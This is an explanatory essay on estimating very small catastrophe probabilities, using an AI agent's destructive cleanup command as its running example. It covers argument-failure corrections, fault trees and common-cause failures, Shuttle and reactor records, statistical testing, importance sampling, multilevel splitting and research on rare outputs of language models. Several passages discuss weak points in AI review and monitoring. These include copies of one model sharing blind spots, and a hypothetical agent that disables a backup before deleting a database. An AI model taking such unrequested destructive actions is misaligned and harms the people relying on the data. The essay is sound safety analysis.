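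Alexander makes an exception for lotteries. If a billion people each hold one ticket, Bob's chance of winning is 1 in a billion. Doubts about the lottery's honesty do not raise it, because nobody has more reason to suspect that it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The correction applies when a chain of reasoning has made a probability far lower than it would otherwise have been, whereas Bob's 1 in a billion is the starting point. A commenter replied that one might have misheard "million" as "billion".

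### Dropping a pencil

If no argument is certain, no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

A commenter on Schneier's blog parodied the paper with a theory of "pencilets", in which the natural state of all matter is a pencil and dropping one hard enough will convert the universe to that state. If the physicists' objections have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets have a 1 in 10 chance of being real in that case, the probability of doom is 1 in 100,000. The commenter put the expected deaths among 6 billion people in the millions, but the correct figure is 60,000.

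The weak point is the 1 in 10. There was no reason to believe in pencilets before anyone argued against them, and a flaw in that argument would not be a reason to believe in them. A collider is different if theories that physicists take seriously allow it to make black holes. Johnson makes the same distinction about a physicist's joke that the LHC might produce man-eating dragons. Quantum mechanics allows a minute chance of almost anything, but critics of the LHC had described a specific way it could cause harm.

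Another commenter made a more serious version of the pencil objection, suggesting that *not* running the LHC might lead to extinction if its discoveries proved essential for a technology that humanity needs. Kent accepts a milder form, that the chance that the research brings some very large benefit may not be small compared with the tiny risks at issue. In the running example, refraining has a value of zero, so the whole correction counts against acting. If not running the cleanup command could also destroy the database, say because a full disk corrupts it, the agent has to apply the formula to both options and compare the results.

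*Big Bang, Low Bar* connects the worry with "Pascal's mugging", the problem that people who take tiny probabilities seriously seem open to manipulation by anyone who claims large enough stakes. It calls the objection reasonable and looks to expertise for a practical answer. The formula can't supply one, because a large enough penalty can make up for any probability above zero, however small. Setting a minimum for probability estimates would make this worse, since it would give pencilets a probability that no evidence supports.

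### Applying the argument to itself

Ord and colleagues' own reasoning could be wrong as well. They suppose, pessimistically, a 90% chance that one should take reported probabilities at face value after all. In their example, the result is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. In the running example, the same doubt gives about 1.1 in a million, just above break-even, and acting is worth −0.1. The agent should refrain if it gives the correction even a 10% chance of being right.

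They also say that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed. This is too strong, because although the formula is a theorem, someone who uses a bad value for $P(X \mid \neg A)$ will get a bad answer even if decision theory is sound. In the running example, the correction would have been harmless with a starting figure of 1 in 10,000, but an agent that used 1 in 100 would have turned down a good opportunity.

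### Adding a second argument

The chance of a flaw never reaches zero, but a second argument for the same conclusion can reduce it. Suppose the agent finds one that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 100 when both fail, this adds 1 in 100 million to the reported 1 in 10 million. The total is 1.1 in 10 million, and acting is worth +0.89. Making the first argument's estimate a thousand times smaller instead would barely have reduced the total chance of catastrophe.

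Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's work on the LHC for this kind of layering. Giddings and Mangano first argue that several physical theories all imply that small black holes decay quickly. They then argue that black holes that didn't decay would also keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would produce these charged black holes too, and the ones that stopped inside the Earth would have had billions of years to harm it. Finally, they argue that black holes that were both stable and neutral would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A reader who doubts Hawking radiation can still accept this last argument.

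It is hard to find arguments that fail independently. Kent warned that the theoretical and observational arguments about RHIC share assumptions, so that if the theory of strangelets were wrong, the limits physicists had derived from the Moon and supernovae might be wrong too. A shared assumption can therefore produce a common-cause failure, in which both arguments fail together. If one in ten of the flaws that defeat the agent's first argument also defeats the second, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the corrected estimate is 1.1 in a million, and the agent should refrain after all.

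Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, deriving the probability from a different theory or model, and having a "red team" argue for danger while a "blue team" attempts an objective assessment. Kent wrote the 2000 paper as this kind of devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues expect these methods to cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases, though they cite no measurements. If two arguments share a tenth of their flaws, adding the second cannot cut the probability of error by more than a factor of ten, however good it is.

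## Checking a probability built by multiplying safeguards

Two safeguards that share a weakness may protect little better than one, like two arguments that share a flaw. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades because they get most of their very small probabilities by multiplying. Few machines have run long enough for anyone to count accidents that happen once in 10 million uses, so engineers estimate how often each safeguard fails, which is easier to observe, and multiply the results.

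### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways one unwanted event can happen. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes the method for NASA. The analyst starts from the unwanted event and works backwards, identifying only the immediate causes at each step. In one of the handbook's examples, unit A sends a signal to units B and C, either of which can pass it on to D, and D sends it to E. If E gets no signal, the immediate cause is that D sent none, which means that either D broke or no signal reached it. An analyst who goes straight from E's missing signal to "nothing reached D" leaves out the possibility that D broke.

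The tree has an OR gate where any one of several causes is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities (a good approximation while they are small). It has an AND gate where all the causes have to occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The branches end at parts with failure data. If B and C each break 1 time in 1,000, and they break independently, both break 1 time in a million. But both also need a signal from A, so a fault in A stops both from working. The tree accounts for this because A has its own branch.

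For the cleanup command, the unwanted event would be permanent loss of the database. An AND gate could join three causes: the agent writes a destructive command, the permission filter lets it through, and the backup is useless.

### The beta-factor model

Dependences that the analyst has not drawn are harder to deal with. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention valves installed backwards and never tested, and design flaws that several engines shared. Each is a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several safeguards at once.

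Their numerical example has three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9},$$

or 1 in a billion. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that defeats all three. The first safeguard still fails 1 time in 1,000, and in 1 of every 100 such cases the other two fail with it:

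$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}.$$

The result is 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. With the running example's benefit and penalty, an action that seemed worth almost the full benefit is worth −9.

This is the *beta-factor model*, the most common way to allow for shared causes. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group. For $n$ safeguards that each fail with probability $p$,

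$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^n.$$

The number of safeguards affects only the second term, which is already negligible with three. Adding a fourth would cut the probability calculated by assuming independence to 1 in a trillion, but the total would stay at 1 in 100,000. To reach the break-even probability of 1 in a million, an engineer would have to reduce β to 0.1% or make each safeguard fail a tenth as often.

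Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, and reliable equipment has few failures on record. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 uses produces about 100 failures in 100,000 uses, and at a β of 1% only about one would be shared. Someone who has seen 20 failures, all of them separate, can't tell whether β is 1% or 0.1%, although the choice may depend on which it is.

The model also assumes, crudely, that a shared cause always disables the whole group. More elaborate versions, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities for causes that disable two components, three, and so on. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest including a common-cause term for any set of identical active parts (valves and pumps, but not pipes), then varying it to see how much the total changes.

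### What the Space Shuttle's record showed

Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk differed by a factor of a thousand before Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman (1986) found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

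Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports a final record of 133 successful missions and two losses. That is 1 loss in 68 flights, but with only two losses, the 95% confidence interval for the average risk runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. We therefore can't use the record to distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from 1 in 200. We can use it to reject the managers' figure, under which the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million.

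That figure is better evidence against invented inputs than against multiplying, though, because it did not come from a fault tree. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces it to a NASA safety analysis that classed a booster fracture as "remote", which a separate table translated as 1 in 100,000. NASA's chief engineer defended the number as engineering judgement. An earlier study had reported that between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 solid-fuel rockets failed, but the committee overseeing the work decided to assume 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A proper risk analysis after the accident estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of 2, which is close to the final record.

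Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) tested the method more rigorously in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They took NASA's risk model from the end of the shuttle programme and removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five.

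Their comparison relies on *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used the late model to calculate the risk of earlier flights. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped once the accidents had exposed its main causes. The early figures need some caution too, because at a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of the 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident would have been only 12%.

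### Counting core melts

The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scale risk assessment of nuclear power plants, put the chance that a US reactor's core would melt at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the study also contained the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures, so it did not simply multiply failure probabilities as if all failures were independent.

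Observed rates depend on what one counts.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three melted cores counted separately | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl only | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fukushima only | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Windscale | 14,000 | 1 in 4,600 |

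Benjamin and colleagues start from the first count, which is four times the prediction. They also use the count over 4,000 reactor-years to argue that the early risk may have been ten times the prediction. This is less convincing, because a period chosen for its two accidents will show a high rate. They count Fukushima alone when they include only accidents that the study's method covered. At Three Mile Island in 1979, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, which the study had not included. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time modelled. Only Fukushima in 2011 came from a kind of risk that analysts knew about, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years agrees well with 1 in 20,000. On this reading, the study was about right on the risks it listed, but most of the accidents came from risks it had left out.

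IMechE, Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, got the last figure in the table by including Windscale, where a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire in 1957. The anti-nuclear group WISE cites a total of about 20 core melts in military and commercial reactors since the early 1950s. Calculating a rate from that total would also require the military reactors' operating years, and the rate would include reactors that the 1975 study never examined. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* counts accidents by their cost in dollars instead of using the official severity scale. This gives more than three times as many events, which makes the statistics firmer, but an expensive accident doesn't necessarily involve a melted core, so the larger count doesn't directly test the prediction.

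One tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. A statistician estimating how often a given reactor melts down would count three events, but treating them as independent would overstate the estimate's precision. NRC guidance now discusses common causes that affect multiple reactor units.

Even the plain count of three accidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. That casts doubt on the study but doesn't refute it, especially as two of the three accidents happened outside the United States, one of them in a Soviet-designed reactor. We can learn almost nothing from observation about newer designs. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports that the manufacturer Areva claimed one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor, a figure the physicist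 M. V. Ramana considers misleading. Even if all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were EPRs, the claim would imply only one such accident in about 3,600 years.

### In defence of risk assessment

Engineers who build fault trees often reply that the total was never the main purpose. Stamatelatos and colleagues credit the method with exposing weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed. The Reactor Safety Study's total was probably too low, but it was still useful. A core melt probability of 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor means one melt every 40 years on average among about 500 reactors, which was more than people had assumed. According to GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, this showed the need to plan for severe accidents.

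NASA also had an estimate that was probably too pessimistic. In the 1960s, a General Electric study put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely at less than 5%. NASA's administrator stopped the work because he feared the number would do irreparable harm if it became public. Apollo then succeeded without losing anyone in space. Jones nevertheless blames the Shuttle disasters on the decision to abandon risk analysis, because designers who had no estimate of the danger put the crew beside the rockets and gave them no means of escape. Jones may be right, but the committee that replaced the boosters' failure record with its own assumption could have replaced any other unwelcome result in the same way.

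The defence works best for comparisons. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency uses calculated core-damage frequencies to show how reactor designs have improved between generations, and the ranking can still be correct if the same omissions affect every design. Hamlin likewise recommends risk assessment to new programmes for finding out which risks matter most, though the Shuttle's most important risks became apparent only after the accidents. An agent that has to compare the total with a break-even probability needs more than a ranking, and the total is a fault tree's least reliable output.

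### Looking for what the tree leaves out

A reviewer of such a total can start with the AND gates, where multiplication makes the number small, and list what the safeguards at each gate share. The filter and the backup in the cleanup example might run on the same disk, use the same administrator's password or read the same list of protected folders. If an outdated list omits the live database, the filter will allow the command and the backup will have no copy of the database. The list then needs its own branch in the tree, as unit A had.

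Shared assumptions are harder to find because they don't appear on any diagram of the equipment. If someone labelled the live database "test", the agent, the filter and a human reviewer might all rely on that label without any part of the system having broken. One way to find such assumptions is to ask which single false assumption would let the harm through even if every safeguard worked as designed.

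Finding a fault in one safeguard should also change the failure estimate for similar safeguards. When an inspection finds a deficiency in one component at a nuclear plant, the NRC adjusts the probability of common-cause failure for the whole group of similar components, which often accounts for much of the finding's importance. Likewise, a team that repairs one faulty filter also needs to revise its estimate for the others.

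No one can list every failure mode that a fault tree omits, but some categories are predictably missing. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that fault trees generally leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something that no procedure asked for, because nobody can set a limit on what such a person might do. An AI agent that devises its own commands can make this kind of error. It might switch off the backup to free disk space and then delete the database, and a fault tree that treats the backup as passive equipment has no branch for that sequence.

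Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for risks missing from the calculation, based on the early performance of launch vehicles and other systems. For a new system with unfamiliar technology and significant time pressure, they would add about four times the calculated risk, and under extreme pressure up to nine times. With the larger margin, the agent's 1 in 10 million becomes 1 in a million, exactly break-even. A multiple is reasonable for rockets that fail once in ten or a hundred flights, but much less safe for tiny probabilities. If the calculated risk fell by a factor of ten, the allowance for omissions would too, even if nobody had looked for omissions. The correction for argument failure avoids this by adding an amount that does not shrink with the estimate.

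### Comparing near misses with the prediction

A fault tree also predicts how often things should almost go wrong, and a reviewer can check those predictions long before any catastrophe. For the three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000, the expected numbers in 100,000 uses are:

| | Independent failures | 1% of failures shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one safeguard fails | 299 | 296 |
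| Exactly two fail | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three fail | 0.0001 | 1 |

If two safeguards fail together within the first 10,000 uses, the assumption of independence is doubtful, because the chance of that would be only 3% if they were independent. A log without double failures is much weaker evidence in favor of independence. Under the beta-factor model, a shared cause defeats all three safeguards at once, so the first sign of it would be the catastrophe. Double failures give a warning only if some shared causes defeat two safeguards but not the third, and if those failures can be observed. If the filter blocks a command and the process stops there, nobody learns whether the other safeguards would have caught it, so every safeguard should examine every command, including those that another has already blocked.

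Feynman's account of the Shuttle's O-rings describes how people can draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. The rubber rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam has cracked a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge was designed not to crack, so it has no safety factor. The O-rings were likewise designed not to erode, and any erosion meant that the engineers had misunderstood something. A reviewer should therefore check how far a near miss departed from the model's prediction, as well as how close it came to disaster. Jones describes the same pattern in the loss of Columbia in 2003, after foam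 had struck the Shuttle's heat shield on many earlier flights.

### Several copies of one model

Suppose that an agent writes a destructive command 1 time in 1,000 and sends every command to two reviewers, which are copies of the same AI model. Each copy misses 1 destructive command in 100. Multiplying gives

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7},$$

the agent's estimate of 1 in 10 million. If the two copies miss exactly the same commands, the second review adds nothing and the probability is 1 in 100,000, the true value in the running example. For acting to be worthwhile, the second copy would have to catch more than nine in ten of the destructive commands that the first one missed.

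The result could be worse if the agent is a third copy of the model. A miss rate of 1 in 100 may hold for mistakes in general, but the agent's mistakes have already seemed correct to this model at least once. If both copies approved the same half of them, the probability of harm would be 1 in 2,000 and acting would be worth −499.

Similarly, the Shuttle had four identical flight computers that ran the same program on the same inputs, and if one disagreed with the others, the system removed it. This protected against a broken machine, but a mistake in the program would have produced four matching wrong answers. NASA therefore relied on other measures for the software, including a separate group that tested it as a suspicious customer would. The Shuttle also had a fifth, independent computer that could handle the descent.

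Comparing several copies of a model can catch slips that vary from one run to the next, but not a misunderstanding that all the copies have. A model from another developer may share fewer blind spots, although it probably learned from much of the same text. If a backup that the agent has no permission to delete fails, the cause is more likely to be unrelated to the model's mistakes.

A tester can measure how often two reviewers miss the same destructive command. Out of 10,000 destructive commands, each copy should miss about 100. Both would miss about one if the copies were independent, and ten at break-even. An agent that writes one destructive command in 1,000 has to produce 10 million commands to supply 10,000 genuine mistakes, so the tester will have to plant most of the mistakes, and planted ones may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

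## Bounding a rare event by testing and simulation

A tester can also skip the fault tree, run the whole action many times and count the disasters. For the cleanup command, each trial would run the command on a disposable copy of a machine, picked at random from those the agent works on, and check whether the database survives. If it survives every trial, the tester has to work out how tightly those trials bound the probability of disaster.

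### The rule of three

If each trial ends in harm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05, \qquad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the *rule of three*, a tester needs about 3 million clean trials to show that a risk is below the break-even probability of 1 in a million. After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the break-even probability.

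In the running example, a test of 3 million trials would almost certainly expose the agent's error, since a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 30 disasters. But the test would also reject many safe actions. Even if the agent's estimate of 1 in 10 million were correct, 3 million trials would have a 26% chance of producing at least one disaster. A test that allows one disaster needs about 4.7 million trials to give the same bound.

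The upper bound is also the wrong number to multiply by the penalty, because the expected penalty depends on the mean probability. To get a mean from tests in which the event never occurred, the tester has to state what they believed about its probability before testing.

### How much the prior matters

In Bayesian statistics, the *prior* is the belief before the test. The tester multiplies the prior weight of each possible $p$ by $(1-p)^n$, the chance of a clean record given that $p$, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table shows the result for four priors.

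| Belief before the test | Mean after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that favours values near 0 and 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Half on 1 in 10 million, half on 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 208,000 | 233,000 |
| 99% that harm is impossible, 1% spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 100 |

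The same 10,000 trials give means that differ by a factor of a million, depending on the prior. Under the first prior, a command that has passed 10,000 trials has only an even chance of passing the next 10,000. The last prior gives such a low mean because most of its 1% is on large probabilities, which a short test would have exposed. If the whole 1% had been on a probability of 1 in 10,000, the mean after the test would be more than 3,000 times higher.

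### Why testing could not certify flight software

Engineers faced these numbers when they put computers in control of aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the usual requirement, a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. At 1 in a billion for ten hours, a single system would run for about 1.1 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

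Reliability growth models were meant to reduce the amount of testing needed. Engineers fix each bug they find in testing, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over its first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

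Multiplying the failure rates of program versions written by separate teams doesn't help either, because no feasible experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reviewed a similar list of methods, including informal arguments from good engineering practice, and concluded that combining the evidence raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but not far enough. Even so, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

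The cleanup command in the running example is easier to test than flight control software because an agent runs it only now and then. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a day, which engineers can test at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. They set this case aside because flight control software handles ten or more inputs per second, but the cleanup command is much closer to the slow system. At a tenth of a second each, 3 million trials take three and a half days. If each trial means restoring a large database and takes ten minutes, 1,000 machines could finish in three weeks. A well-funded tester could therefore test for a break-even probability of 1 in a million, if they can check automatically whether each database survived. With a penalty a thousand times larger, the test would need 3 billion trials.

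### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers usually know something besides the test record, such as how the command works, but rarely enough to specify a full prior. Researchers at City University in London developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The assessor commits to one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 10 million." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the highest mean probability of harm after the test.

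Let $\varepsilon$ be the low value in the statement and $\theta$ the confidence in it. The remaining $1-\theta$ could lie on any higher probability $x$. Its contribution to the mean is proportional to $x(1-x)^n$, the harm it would do multiplied by the chance that the test missed it. A large $x$ would have shown up in the test, and a tiny $x$ does little harm, so the worst case lies in between. The product is largest near $x = 1/n$, where it is about $0.37/n$. For a long test, this leads to the bound

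$$\text{mean} \le \varepsilon + \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{0.37}{n}.$$

If the agent is 90% confident in the estimate of 1 in 10 million, it needs about 45,000 clean trials to reach break-even. At 99% confidence it needs about 4,100, and at 99.9% about 410.

The last figure matches the 1 in 1,000 that the correction for argument failure used for the chance of a flaw. For that correction, the agent had to guess how likely harm was given a flaw, but here it can use the results of 410 clean trials instead.

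The number of trials needed depends on how confident the assessor already is in the safety argument. Strigini, who has spent decades on these questions, said in a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". An assessor who therefore claims only 50% confidence needs about 400,000 clean trials. A flaw in the argument may also keep the test from revealing the danger. If nobody knows that some machines have a hidden link to the live database, the disposable copies may lack that link, and the command will pass however many trials the tester runs.

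### Importance sampling

In plain sampling, nearly all trials are cases where nothing could go wrong. *Importance sampling* tests dangerous cases more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the probability estimate for that oversampling.

Suppose the cleanup command can destroy the database only on machines where a temporary folder contains a hidden link to it. One machine in 10,000 has such a link, and the command follows it 1 time in 10, so the probability of harm is 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary trials, the tester would encounter about one machine with the link and probably see no harm.

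The tester instead puts a link on half of the test machines. Of 10,000 trials, about 5,000 now involve a link, and about 500 end with the database destroyed. Each loss gets a weight, which is the real frequency of linked machines divided by their frequency in the test:

$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/2} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}.$$

Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of trials gives

$$\frac{500 \times 1/5{,}000}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

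which is correct. The standard error is about 4%, and plain sampling would need about 50 million trials to match it. In general, if inputs $x$ have probability $p(x)$ in reality and $q(x)$ in the test,

$$P(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{harm}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{harm}]$ is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise.

The tester has to know which kinds of machine are at risk. Suppose the command also destroys the database on 1 in 100,000 machines without a link, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true probability is now 2 in 100,000. The test includes only 5,000 unlinked machines, so there is a 95% chance that none of them shows the problem, and the estimate is then half the true probability. If one machine does show it, its weight is about 2 and the estimate jumps to 21 in 100,000. The estimates are "unbiased", meaning that they average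 out to the true probability over many repetitions of the test, but someone who runs the test once will get an estimate that is much too low or much too high.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* requires less knowledge of where the danger lies. It uses a score that rises as a run gets closer to harm, such as the number of files around the database that the command deletes. The tester then works in rounds.

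1. Simulate 1,000 runs and score each one.
2. Set a threshold that the 100 highest-scoring runs reach. A run clears it with a probability of about 1 in 10.
3. Discard the other 900 runs and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes it back below the threshold. The copies spread out over the different ways of getting that far.
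5. Score the new runs, set a higher threshold and repeat until the threshold is harm itself.

If reaching the rare event means clearing five thresholds, each with a chance of 1 in 10, the estimate is $(1/10)^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Like a fault tree's total, this is a product of larger probabilities. But the tester measures each factor among runs that have already cleared the previous threshold, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent. Under ideal conditions, these 5,000 runs give a standard error of about 20% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need more than 2 million runs to match that.

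Small errors in the factors multiply, though. If the copies don't spread out properly and each of the five factors comes out 20% too low, the estimate is about a third of the true value. The method also depends on near misses to guide the runs toward the failure. If someone has labelled the live database "test", the command may delete it without a near miss first.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

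A language model can answer billions of queries after being tested on a few thousand, so researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never propose something catastrophic, and a detector that recognises such proposals. A red team would usually search for inputs that set off the detector. If such inputs are rare enough, the search finds none, so it can't distinguish a tiny probability of a catastrophic proposal from zero.

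The Center therefore wants to estimate the probability from the model's internal workings, without having to find a bad input. If a proposal counts as catastrophic only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1 time in 100, multiplying the probabilities gives $(1/100)^{20}$, or 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. As in fault trees, this multiplication fails when the features share causes. The Center illustrates the problem with a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks that the two match. They always do, but a method that treats the layers separately estimates the chance of a match at 50%. When the Center published this approach, its methods had not beaten importance sampling.

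Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the comparison on three small models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and measured how often a particular token was the model's top choice for the next one. They used eight kinds of string, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per kind, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each method about 65,000 runs, usually too few for plain sampling to find the target even once.

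One of the importance samplers adjusts the odds of each token in the string separately, according to how much that token tends to favour the target. Another takes a random walk through whole strings, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that favour the target only in combination. The random walk did better on the four-layer model, while the simpler sampler did better on the one-layer model. A third method splits the model's internal state into two parts, assumes they are independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It did worse than both importance samplers, and more samples didn't close the gap, because the two parts were not independent.

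The random walk's estimates for the four-layer model are typically off by a factor of 5, judging by the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report. Guessing the same well-chosen number for every token is typically off by a factor of 14. The agent in the running example can tolerate an underestimate of up to a factor of 10, so an error of a factor of 5 would usually be acceptable. But the random walk's typical error ranged from less than a factor of 3 to more than a factor of 10, depending on the kind of string.

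Even these figures overstate how well the methods work. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero because no sampled string had produced the target. An agent that multiplied such an estimate by a penalty would accept the risk of any penalty, however large. Wu and Hilton replaced the zeros by fitting a correction curve to each method's results, which requires the true probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have those in practice.

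Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make this objection and score the methods without the correction, using a rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also apply multilevel splitting to the same models and targets. The splitting score is the target token's lead over the strongest alternative, and the rare event is a lead above zero. A word can't be changed slightly, so they make the small changes to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before it chooses a token. To keep the changed activations realistic, they fit a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the activations that ordinary strings produce. In tuning runs, using a bell curve instead typically made the loss about five times as large.

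The importance samplers' estimates often fell to zero on the rarest tokens. Splitting mostly avoided this. Its estimates were also centred closer to the true values than those from the method that recombines two halves, which tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for first on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombining method beat splitting because it tended to overestimate.

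Some of splitting's estimates for single tokens were still much too low, especially for strings of hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to a fitted distribution that did not match the tails. Depending on the method, the spread of errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The reference values are also imprecise for the smallest probabilities, since an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Some of the activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any text.

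Harmful replies usually span more than one token. Parulekar and Liu describe how Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to such a reply. They steer a copy of the model towards unsafe replies and use importance sampling to correct for the steering, which needs far fewer samples than plain testing.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use a few hundred queries to predict how a model will behave over tens of thousands. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks harmless in a single try may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that behaviour. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the queries with the highest elicitation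 probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high those probabilities will go.

They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly at high enough scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From a test of 1,000 queries, they can then estimate the score that only 1 query in 100,000 would reach.

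The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

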